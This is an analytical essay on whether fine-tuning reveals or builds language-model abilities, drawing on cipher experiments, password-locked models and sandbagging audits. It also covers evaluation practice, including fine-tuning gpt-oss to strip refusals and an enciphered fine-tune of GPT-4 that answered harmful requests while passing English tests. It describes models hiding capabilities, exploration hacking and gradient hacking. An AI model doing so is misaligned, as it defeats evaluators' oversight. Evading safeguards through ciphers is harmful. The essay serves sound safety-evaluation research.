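The key is a table of only 88 bits, but even a small table can be hard to use. The Braille alphabet fits on an index card, and reading it by touch still takes a lot of practice. So a model that already knows English and can spell may need to build more than the key's size suggests.

How much a model has to learn depends on how it reads the ciphertext. If it can split every token into letters, it may need little beyond the key. If it instead learns the meaning of each chunk of ciphertext separately, learning 5,000 chunks at about 12 bits each would take about 60,000 bits, nearly 700 times the size of the key.

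A second argument is that the training text consisted of everyday requests, yet the model could answer science questions in cipher. The model must surely have known the science before training, but that doesn't show that it already knew the cipher. A chemist who learns Braille can read a chemistry textbook in it straight away without having known Braille all along. The result shows that the model could apply the new skill to old knowledge without separate training in each subject.

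The third argument is based on the model's internal processing. Fang and Marks's model apparently still worked in English while it wrote in ROT-13, with a conversion step near its last layers. The dispute is over whether training created that step. Fang and Marks only examined the layers after training, so their readings don't show whether the model could already convert its words into cipher before training.

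Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can leave a model's earlier abilities largely intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers fine-tuned a model to stop writing stories with a twist. Its scores for writing such stories dropped to nearly zero, so anyone testing its behaviour would have concluded that the ability was gone. But fine-tuning the model to write them again easily restored the ability.

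The researchers also checked whether the model's internal activity still contained enough information to identify the kind of story. At the lower of two learning rates, none of the fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of that information. The result at the higher rate was similar but weaker. The model seems to have stopped writing these stories while keeping much of what it needed to write them. Researchers can test the same idea more strictly with models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password.

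The hidden ability came back easily, but an ability that a model picks up easily was not necessarily hidden. It may instead be new and simple. The model with the hidden ability had learned about twists in its original training, whereas GPT-4 had never seen the random alphabet.

### The case that training created it

The amount of cipher training GPT-4 received, 21 million tokens, doesn't necessarily mean that training created the ability. Halawi and colleagues may have supplied more than GPT-4 needed, since a tenth as many examples had already taken it to 67%. Each step of fine-tuning also changes the weights only slightly, so even a simple adjustment may take many steps.

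Harding and Sharadin's comparison with the original training supports the opposite conclusion. If a model's original training used ten trillion tokens, 21 million more would be about two millionths of that. By this standard, needing so little extra training would count as evidence that GPT-4 already had the ability.

This standard can mislead because even a tiny share of the computing used in a huge training run can be enough to create an ability. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. GPT-4's size isn't public, but fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 21 million tokens would take about 9 × 10^18 operations. Shen and Smith trained their 85-million-parameter codebreaking network from scratch on 200,000 batches of 96 quotations, none longer than 300 characters, which took at most about 3 × 10^18 operations. A fine-tuning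 run on this scale therefore uses at least as much computing as training a good codebreaker from scratch, so its small size relative to the original training is weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

GPT-4 also did better after 20,000 examples than after 2,000. If it only had to work out the key, it should have stopped improving much sooner. At ordinary English letter frequencies, it takes about 2,000 letters on average for every letter of the alphabet to appear, and a handful of training examples contain that many. Even in the smaller run, GPT-4 saw the whole key hundreds of times, so the later gains must have come mostly from getting better at using it.

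This is better evidence than the token count that training created the ability, but it isn't conclusive, because training could instead have made an existing ability more dependable.

Finally, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed after the same lesson. Knowing the science and seeing the key evidently weren't enough, so the task must require some further skill. We can't tell from this failure whether GPT-4 had that skill beforehand. Larger models may be better at learning new things, or GPT-4 may have had more to build on. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because GPT-4 was already far better than GPT-3.5 at the common shift ciphers.

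A model's size can affect how well it learns even when it has no earlier ability to reveal. Shen and Smith trained networks of six sizes from scratch, from 0.5 million to 308 million parameters. The smaller ones levelled off at higher error rates, and at that point a bigger network helped more than further training. Networks with more than 85 million parameters did no better, at least within 100,000 training steps.

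### Networks that started from nothing

A model that can decode messages it has never seen may still have learned to do so in training. In two studies, networks started from random weights, with no prior exposure to English or ciphers. After training, they could decode text encrypted with keys that were not in their training data.

Shen and Smith tested how many keys a network must be trained on before it learns a general method. They repeated the same training with pools of 10, 100, 250, 500, 750, 1,000, 1,500, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 keys. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, or about 4.8 million enciphered quotations, and they tested each network on keys drawn from all 26! possibilities. The threshold for learning a general method lay between 1,000 and 1,500 keys.

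All the networks reached low error on their training keys. Those that failed on new keys reached it much faster, which suggests that they had memorised the keys in their pool. In the runs with 750 and 1,000 keys, accuracy on new keys was high early on, then fell quickly and only partly recovered. Testing only the finished networks would have missed their higher accuracy earlier in training.

The network in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* was smaller, with 9.5 million parameters and a vocabulary of just the 26 letters. Each training prompt alternated ciphertext letters with their plaintext letters, and the network had to predict the next plaintext letter. After training on 20,000 batches of 64 prompts, it did slightly better on new keys than the lookup and letter-frequency decoders.

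It also stayed close to those decoders on strings of random letters, where knowledge of English couldn't help. It needed more letter pairs to reach the same accuracy there, as anyone would, because letters repeat less often in random text. After 26 pairs, the chance that the next letter has already appeared is about 76% in English text and 64% in random text.

The same study shows how narrow a created ability can be. The Vigenère cipher uses a keyword to shift each letter by a different amount, repeating the keyword as needed. A network trained only on 32-letter keywords decoded perfectly once it had seen 32 letter pairs. On 20-letter keywords, it stayed near chance no matter how many pairs it saw. It succeeded on 16-letter keywords, but again needed about 32 pairs, twice as many as necessary.

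The paper concludes that the network can generalise to shorter keywords if it has enough context. I think a simpler explanation is that a 16-letter keyword written twice is a 32-letter keyword, so the network could handle it by looking back 32 places, as it had learned to do. This doesn't work for a 20-letter keyword, because 20 doesn't divide 32. When the researchers trained a network on keywords of 4 to 32 letters, its accuracy levelled off at around 70%, even with 1,535 pairs in the prompt. A simple search program needed only 32 pairs to decode perfectly.

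Shen and Smith's work also bears on the argument that relies on finding English in a model's layers. Using a method much like Logit Lens, they found that early layers mostly got the letter frequencies right, while later ones assembled words. For one quotation, a version of the network had "icarination" after layer 8 of 12, "iralination" after layer 9 and "imagination" after layer 10. The network had no ability in English before training, yet its middle layers contained near-English afterwards. The comparison with Fang and Marks is imperfect, because this network was trained to produce English, while theirs was trained to write in ROT-13.

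The two studies show that a network can succeed on unfamiliar keys even if it had no ability before training, but neither shows that training created GPT-4's ability. Both networks received text one letter at a time, which avoided the problem of unfamiliar tokens. They were trained on over a million texts and did not have to answer questions.

### Counting what the model absorbed

How much a model has to learn during training might show whether the training revealed an ability or created one, even if success alone can't. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this amount in bits. They call bringing out a latent capability "eliciting" and adding a missing one "teaching".

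Their measure starts with how well the model predicts each training answer just before it trains on that answer. If the model gives the answer a probability of p, the cost is −log2(p) bits, so a surprising answer costs more than an expected one. They add up these costs over the first pass through the data, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new answers:

excess description length = (cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₙ) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

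Suppose a model needs 200 bits to encode an enciphered answer before training and 50 bits after training on 1,000 examples. If the number falls steadily over the first ten examples and then stays at 50, the bits above 50 add up to about 750. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, they add up to about 75,000. The model starts and finishes at the same level in both cases, but in the second it has absorbed a hundred times as much information.

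Eliciting an ability should take few bits because training only has to specify which of the model's existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where someone might want the reply "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example can show which kind of reply is wanted. Picking ROT-13 from the 25 shift ciphers would be similar, since it takes only 4.6 bits. A random key takes 88 bits, which is more than a choice among familiar options but still very little.

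They also expect the two cases to develop differently as the dataset grows. When training elicits an ability, the average amount the model absorbs per example should fall from the start. When training teaches a new one, that average may rise for a while, because some pieces of knowledge aren't much use until the model has nearly all of them. For example, a reader who knows half the letters of an alphabet can make out few whole words, and learning the last common letters makes many words readable at once.

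The same thing could happen with chunks of ciphertext. If there were 5,000 equally common chunks, a model would have to read about 45,000 chunks on average before it had seen every one. Real chunks vary widely in frequency, so the rarest would take much longer to appear. This is one way more data could keep helping long after the model had seen every letter.

Donoway and colleagues preview results from a companion paper on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They found the two patterns they had predicted. In one experiment, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. The model then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the main task, and the teaching pattern changed to the eliciting one. This is useful evidence because the researchers had taught the earlier skill themselves,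 so they knew the model had it.

Experimenters have also compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of information per trainable weight when training elicited an existing ability, and above 1 bit when it taught a new one. If the lower figures applied to ciphers and the model had to store only the key, an adapter with about 10,000 weights should be enough.

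The measure can mislead because a model may learn the form of an answer very quickly, which can look like eliciting an existing ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Results also depend on the training method, and a high total doesn't distinguish a real skill from a superficial trick. As a control, Donoway and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling the labels, which should bring the total close to zero. For ciphers, scrambling the ciphertext would be a roughly equivalent control.

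Counting bits has a further problem with ciphers, because it measures how much the model learned, which isn't quite the same as whether the ability is new. The random key is new to the model but holds only 88 bits. If the model learned only the key, the measure would probably class the training as eliciting an existing ability, even though the model couldn't have known the key beforehand.

### A partly latent answer

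We can more easily decide whether training revealed or created the ability if we consider separately each thing GPT-4 needed. It already knew the science and English before fine-tuning, but it had to learn the cipher's key. It seems to have already had part of the skill of converting letters, since it could do some of this when it wrote out the steps. The ability to convert a whole question and answer without writing out the steps, despite awkward tokens, was probably mostly new.

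That last judgement is the least certain. If the original GPT-4 could have scored around 80% with the full table in its prompt and room to write out its steps, training mainly taught it to skip writing them. If it would have scored near chance, training must have built much more of the ability. The o1-preview results in KOR-Bench suggest that models trained to reason at length may do better before any fine-tuning, so the answer for GPT-4 may not hold for newer models.

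Teaching the model a second key could show that training on the first left it with a general skill, but not whether that training created the skill or revealed it. To judge that, we would also need to know how much training the first key took. If the second key takes just as long, the model may have learned both quickly because it had the skill all along, or both slowly because it memorises the chunks of each cipher separately.

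An untrained network, whose weights are random, would fail at science questions whichever explanation was right, because it has learned no science. A fairer comparison would use the task of converting random strings of letters, where knowledge of English or chemistry gives no advantage.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. Most of the results in the last column only come close to the test beside them.

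| Test | If the ability was mostly there | If training built it | Closest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the full key and room to write, without training it | It does nearly as well as after training | It does much worse | GPT-4 decoded about a third of the words in shift ciphers; its random-alphabet trial used 25 examples |
| Find the fewest training examples that work | A few dozen are enough | It needs thousands | GPT-4 scored 67% after 2,000 and 80% after 20,000 |
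| Teach a second key after the first | Both take few examples | The first takes many; the second takes fewer only if the skill is general | Kim and Kang trained one model on five token keys at once |
| Teach the same conversion task to a network with random weights | It learns much more slowly than the pretrained model | It learns about as fast | Shen and Smith built a codebreaker from scratch, but on a different task |
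| Look for plaintext in the model's layers before training, with the key in the prompt | Plaintext words are already there | They appear only as scores improve | Fang and Marks found English in the layers after ROT-13 training |
| Limit how many weights can change | About 10,000 are enough | It needs many more | Donoway and colleagues give thresholds for arithmetic and reasoning |

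## How reliably fine-tuning uncovers a hidden ability

Nobody knows how well GPT-4 could have used a random alphabet before its cipher training, so its results can't show how quickly fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already has. To measure that, researchers take a model they know can do a task, train it to do the task badly under ordinary conditions, and then test whether fine-tuning restores its original performance.

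### Models that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Their usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help with any particular problem. If a model solves 60% of the problems with the password and 20% without it, the password lock hides 40 percentage points of accuracy.

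*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls this difference the gap. We can use it to work out how much of the hidden ability an experimenter has recovered without the password:

share recovered = (score after training − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

In the example, a model that reached 50% after fine-tuning would have recovered three-quarters of what the lock hid.

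Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: programming, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They used 40% of the problems to install the lock, a separate 30% to try to undo it, and another 20% to test the results.

### How many demonstrations it took

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written answer gives the model more information than a single choice and is harder to memorise. Picking one of four options conveys at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few such answers without changing how it approaches the questions.

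These numbers count distinct demonstrations. The researchers trained on each small set many times because that worked best. Fine-tuning a model on ten enciphered examples once each is therefore a much weaker test, and a poor result might mean only that the weights hardly changed.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, which was often wrong, became better than Llama 7B but stayed below the scores they reached with the password, no matter how many answers they saw. The models that explained faulty code didn't fully recover when trained on correct reference explanations, but they did when trained on answers from the strong model they imitated when given the password. For a full recovery, demonstrations apparently have to be both correct and close to what the model would write itself.

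Halawi and colleagues' cipher training met both conditions better than one might expect, because a program can encipher text without mistakes and GPT-4 wrote the replies itself. Poor demonstrations are therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-4 needed so many of them.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without any good demonstrations. In one method, the locked model generated 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation, provided the locked model already got enough answers right. In mathematics, the locked model had been trained to imitate such a weak model that it produced few correct answers to train on. The same problem would arise with a cipher if the experimenter rewarded only perfect messages, since even a model that has learned most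 of the key rarely writes one. Rewarding each correct letter would make more sense.

Combining training on demonstrations with training on rewards may help when no one can supply perfect answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that demonstrations followed or accompanied by rewards can reliably restore hidden performance in mathematics, science and competitive programming, even when the supervision comes from a weaker source.

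One of Greenblatt and colleagues' variations is unusually close to a cipher. Instead of using a password, they trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with one notation and badly in Spanish with another. Training it on a few correct Spanish examples was enough to improve its Spanish answers, although the training that created this difference had included no good answers in that form. So a model can sometimes transfer an ability to a different way of writing after very little training. But the model probably knew some Spanish already, and it didn't have to learn a new alphabet.

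### Whether one task unlocks another

Greenblatt and colleagues trained some locked models on 512 demonstrations from only one part of a subject. In mathematics, this restored performance on the other parts as well as demonstrations from the whole subject did. When they locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training it on one also improved its performance on the other. The results for MMLU depended more on which group of subjects they used.

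This still happened when each subject had its own password, though those locks were less effective to begin with. The models may have learned something as general as "give the correct answer". If so, the training only had to switch the model from one existing way of answering to another, so it didn't need to cover each subject.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which training on other tasks didn't help uncover a hidden ability. The paper is about sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which had a hidden ability that a password would reveal. A second team had to find those two without knowing how the first team had trained the models.

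The two locked models, Cedar and Oak, both started as Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar performed below its ability on many tasks, while Oak did so only on computer-security exercises. Training Cedar on one worked answer to a difficult science question raised its score by 17 points on the security exercises and by 41 points at noughts and crosses. Training Oak on an example from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points and had no effect on the security exercises.

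An experimenter who trains a model on enciphered conversation and then tests it on enciphered programming could wrongly conclude from a low score that the model can't write programs in the cipher. Training it on a few enciphered programs as well might raise the score considerably. Someone who trained Oak only on reasoning problems could make the same mistake.

### Prompting compared with one demonstration

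The second team in the audit couldn't train the models during its first 160 person-hours of work. In that time it relied heavily on prompts, including solved examples and sixteen system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). Cedar improved less than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama it had learned to imitate. Some honest models also improved with prompts unrelated to the task, so the team couldn't treat a higher score as a sign of hidden ability. The team classified only one of the five models correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release.

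The team then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. For each task it tried, the team trained the model many times on a single correct solution, by Anthropic's Claude Opus, to a problem that the model had found difficult. Cedar's scores rose above its scores with the password, so the team identified it correctly. The team still got only two of the five models right overall, partly because it ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that one demonstration of a security exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with the team's 8 points from prompting.

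This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning can succeed where prompting fails. Greenblatt and colleagues' models are a weaker test of prompting because the researchers made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts. Their MMLU prompt included one correctly answered question, but it was unlikely to help because they had trained the model to answer badly after seeing it.

Taylor and colleagues cite another study of password-locked models, Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025), as further evidence that fine-tuning on a few samples works. They also cite it on training a model to stop refusing requests, which recovered hidden abilities in earlier work. In the audit, this training failed on both locked models and lowered most of their scores. It may have worked earlier because the training sets were often much closer to the test tasks.

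### When training adds more than was hidden

Oak's password raised its score on the security exercises by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. By the formula above, training recovered around 270% of the hidden ability, so about 22 points of the gain can't have come from removing the lock.

Some of the extra gain may have been ability that the original Llama had but rarely used, and some may have been new. Luck may also have contributed, because the researchers scored the model after each pass through the demonstration and reported the best result. If ten versions of a model each had a 50% chance of solving each of the 78 exercises, independently, the best version would score nearly 9 points above 50% on average. The real versions were related and some exercises were much easier than others, so luck probably added less than that. Choosing the version on one set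 of questions and reporting its score on another avoids this problem.

Models with no hidden ability also improved. One gained 10 points on hard science questions after a single demonstration. The small Llama gained 10 points on reasoning problems, and gained the same amount when the demonstration was a programming solution. A programming solution can't have taught it much about the reasoning problems, so it more likely changed how the model set out its work or attempted a question.

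Noughts and crosses shows how training can raise a score without improving the skill the test is supposed to measure. The computer opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model that had seen one winning game could repeat it and win every time. Most of the models scored nearly 100% after training.

A high score after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that the trained model can pass the test, but it can overstate how much ability was hidden before fine-tuning. A useful control is to give the original, unlocked model the same demonstration. If it also gains 22 points, Oak's extra improvement had little to do with its lock.

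### Why an unlocked model may still be slow to learn

Fine-tuning may uncover an ability locked behind a password more easily than one that a model fails to show for ordinary reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform the task well with the password, so the models had already practised giving good answers, and the lock could be a simple rule about when to give them. They warn that their findings apply less to ordinary failures than to deliberate underperformance, and a model that struggles with a cipher is almost certainly failing for ordinary reasons.

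Researchers tested one version of this worry on small networks of 18 million parameters, which had to apply a sequence of simple functions to a short row of numbers. Some networks learned to do the task properly before they were locked, while others learned with the lock in place from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, although the total was still small. If large models behaved the same way, a task that took four demonstrations might take sixteen, still far fewer than thousands.

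Other evidence also suggests that the locks were fragile. On two of the four tasks, training the locked model on a few of the weak model's own answers made it slightly more accurate, even though it was supposed to be learning to do badly. The improvement was much smaller than with good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training could weaken the lock slightly. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* raises a similar concern about the work on weak supervision: underperformance instilled by narrow fine-tuning may be more superficial than the kind a model develops by itself. It also notes that the tasks were short.

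Some studies use ordinary models instead of locked ones. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares pretrained models with fully fine-tuned copies. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So tiny changes can also raise scores that no lock had lowered. But without a password, nobody can check that the ability was there beforehand. We have to infer it from how little training was necessary, and we want to test that inference on ciphers.

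*Bits That Count* comes closer to checking it, using Donoway and colleagues' measure in controlled experiments that vary whether a model already has relevant knowledge. As before, eliciting an ability took far less information than teaching one, sometimes only a single example. The pattern held for reading comprehension and science questions as well as arithmetic.

A model learning a random alphabet also has to get the key from the training text, whereas a password carries no useful information. Greenblatt and colleagues wouldn't count a model as able to translate single French words if it needed a French–English dictionary in the prompt, since the dictionary would supply the ability. A cipher key doesn't supply the whole ability, because a model still needs the skill to use it. We should expect even a model that fully has this skill to learn a new cipher somewhat more slowly than a locked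 model recovers its mathematics.

### Reading a cipher's learning curve

Suppose an experimenter trains three models on long enciphered replies and tests them on enciphered multiple-choice questions with four options. These scores are invented to show what to look for.

| Different training examples | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 71% | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 78% | 31% | 27% |
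| 1,000 | 80% | 56% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 78% |

A sharp improvement in Model A after fine-tuning on ten examples would suggest that it already had most of the skill and mainly lacked the key. Ten long replies can reveal nearly the whole key, but they contain far too few words for the model to have memorised the enciphered vocabulary of a science exam. The evidence would be stronger if A could also spell made-up names in the cipher. A similar improvement with ROT-13 would be weaker evidence, because the model might only have recognised a cipher it already knew.

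Model C also improves by 22 points after ten examples, but it only reaches chance. The examples probably taught it the answer format, since it may have been writing whole sentences where the test required one enciphered letter. Its progress on the cipher itself comes later and looks much like B's. The size of the first jump alone would wrongly suggest that C had a hidden ability. Training a copy of C on jumbled ciphertext would reveal the error, because that copy would make the same jump.

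Model B's slow climb would suggest that training built much of the skill. Locked models recovered long-answer tasks after one to four demonstrations, so a need for thousands is hard to explain as the same process, even allowing for a more deeply hidden ability and an unfamiliar key. But that comparison only holds if the experimenter trained B in a similar way. Two other explanations need ruling out:

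- The training answers were too short. Locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU even though they definitely had the ability, so a climb over several hundred one-letter answers would be weak evidence that a model lacked it.
- The model had too few chances to learn from each example. If B saw every example once, the run with 10,000 examples also gave it a thousand times as much training as the run with ten.

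The GPT-4 results leave room for the second explanation, because the run with 20,000 examples gave it both more varied text and more training. We would know more if someone had trained GPT-4 repeatedly on ten of the examples and checked its score on new questions after each pass. If it had scored as well that way as it did after 2,000 examples, the size of the larger set would be weak evidence of how much it had to learn.

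A model's average score can level off before the model has learned the whole cipher. Donoway and colleagues point out that learning a rule that applies to only a small share of cases improves the average score by a similarly small amount. The letters j, q, x and z together make up about half a percent of ordinary English, so a model could get all four wrong and still have about 99.5% of letters right. Plotting the rare letters separately would show whether the model has learned them.

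Researchers could also measure how quickly fine-tuning uncovers a hidden skill with ciphers. They would train one copy of a model on many random keys until it could pick up a new key from a few examples, then train it to hide that skill unless the prompt contained a password. Next, they would fine-tune this locked copy and the original model on the same examples of a key new to both, without the password. Suppose the locked copy reached 70% accuracy after 20 examples and the original needed 2,000. The original would then almost certainly have lacked much of the skill. If the locked copy needed 1,500, the original's slow learning would be very weak evidence that it lacked the skill, because a model known to have the skill would have learned almost as slowly.

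## What safety evaluations miss when they only prompt

An evaluator who only prompted GPT-4 would have concluded that it couldn't read text enciphered with a random alphabet. Yet after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples, it answered about 80% of enciphered science questions correctly. Reading a cipher is harmless, but if the ability could help someone build a weapon, the evaluator would have called the model safe even though anyone able to fine-tune it could give it that ability.

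The problem comes up before release, when a developer needs to know the most that anyone could get the model to do. It comes up again if a customer later fine-tunes the model, because the company hosting it then needs to know what that training changed.

### Who can train the model

When a model can't do a task from prompting alone, the risk is limited only if nobody likely to misuse the model can change its weights. The right test before release therefore depends on what access people will have to the model.

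| Who can train the model | Test that fits |
|---|---|
| Only the developer, which keeps the weights secure | Prompting a version that doesn't refuse, with the best available tools |
| Customers, through the developer's service | Fine-tuning through that service, with its safeguards on |
| Anyone, because the weights are public or stolen | Fine-tuning with the data and computing a serious attacker could afford |

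Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. The company behind a closed model decides whether outsiders can train it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also cite Google's instructions for tuning Gemini and a 2024 announcement that customers could fine-tune Anthropic's small model Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon. Companies add and withdraw these services, so the options in late 2026 may be quite different, and an evaluator should check them on the day of the test.

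Access can also widen after the test. If a company starts letting customers fine-tune a model six months after its release, the original prompted result becomes much less informative, even though the model hasn't changed.

### What each kind of evaluation assumes

Capability evaluations test whether a model could do something if it tried, while alignment evaluations test whether it would try. Fine-tuning a model on the task helps mainly with capability evaluations. If a model builds a working cyberattack after being trained on cyberattacks, that shows it can learn to build one, but not that it would have done so without being asked.

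Each way of measuring a capability rests on a different assumption:

- With prompting alone, the evaluator assumes that the model isn't deliberately doing badly. A wrong answer costs the model nothing, so nothing in the procedure would correct this.
- With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, the evaluator assumes that it will sometimes succeed during training. A model that avoids every good answer leaves nothing to reward. Researchers call doing this on purpose exploration hacking.
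- With supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, drawn from the same source as the test, the evaluator assumes that the model can't steer its own training. Steering it, known as gradient hacking, would require the model to predict how training will change its weights and to behave in a way that alters those changes.

Gradient hacking seems much harder than giving a wrong answer, so supervised fine-tuning looks like the most trustworthy of these tests. But for many dangerous tasks, nobody can write good demonstrations, so evaluators have to rely on rewards, perhaps after starting the model on weaker examples.

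Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes gradient hacking as Evan Hubinger's main reason for thinking that supervised fine-tuning might fail, but treats "boring failures" as the greater concern. A model might need more training examples than anyone has. It might also do worse by copying people than by working in its own way. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Training them on human solutions might have taught them a less effective method.

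The post also distinguishes between bounding what people could make the model do and bounding what the model might do by itself once it is in use. For the first, the evaluators stand in for attackers, so they need at least as much skill and money. For the second, prompting a version trained to be helpful with everything may be enough, provided the evaluator can rule out narrow, deliberate underperformance. That training would probably remove a general reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects, but it might not remove a habit of failing only on the most important safety tests.

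Prompting is therefore a reasonable test of a closed model under some conditions. But evaluators have to justify it again for each new model, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a test.

### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

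Under OpenAI's framework, testers try to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract. They use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should also match the test to the access they expect people to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, since people may later find better ways to use it.

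The framework also covers changes in access. Releasing an existing model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can require a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies. But when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has already placed below High, it ordinarily won't add safety measures unless it has reason to believe the model has become significantly more capable.

These rules fit the argument about access fairly well, but they leave much to judgement. "Expected access" clearly includes downloading published weights. It is less clear how hard testers should train a closed model that someone might steal, or how many kinds of training data they should try before a developer opens a fine-tuning service. OpenAI has separate security requirements to make theft less likely, but these reduce the need to test for what a thief could do only as far as the security works.

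The 2025 wording of the Preparedness Framework is good evidence of what OpenAI committed to when it tested its open-weight models, but it may not match what the company does now. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how the company's practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

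### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before the release, the researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

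They first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text.

The released model scored zero on a test of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts. The zero was a fair measure of how the released model behaved, but it was almost no help in predicting what someone with the weights could get from it.

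The trained model was still below the expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below High, and the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the internal biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more tests, on which the trained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

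Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The trained model had a browser, but 74% of the time it didn't try to use it, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. It usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising idea. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points.

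Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and using the browser. But in the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, and browsing didn't help much. So a careful prompted test, using a version without refusals and with a good browser, might have revealed much of the biological ability. In cybersecurity, the prompted result was already close to what training could achieve. By contrast, long training made a large difference for GPT-4 on the random alphabet.

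According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the trained model didn't reach High in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

That conclusion seems reasonable for the training OpenAI tried, but "worst case" is too strong. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. Their cybersecurity exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Someone could also train the model on the kinds of biological documents OpenAI had filtered out, which might add knowledge that reinforcement learning can't.

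The study didn't give the other open-weight models the same training, so it probably underestimates what they could do and overstates how much gpt-oss added. It also warns against judging a model only by how much it adds to existing ones. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model it was testing. It kept the versions it had trained to be dangerous private, so outsiders can't examine them. But the weights of gpt-oss are public, and a well-funded outside group could attempt a similar experiment.

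### When a customer has already trained the model

In the second case, the model has already been trained. Halawi and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 looked safe when they tested it in English but complied with harmful requests in the cipher it had learned.

To find the change by prompting, an evaluator would have had to suspect a cipher, learn it and ask questions in it, because more questions in English wouldn't have revealed the change. An evaluator who sees only the finished model may have little reason to try this.

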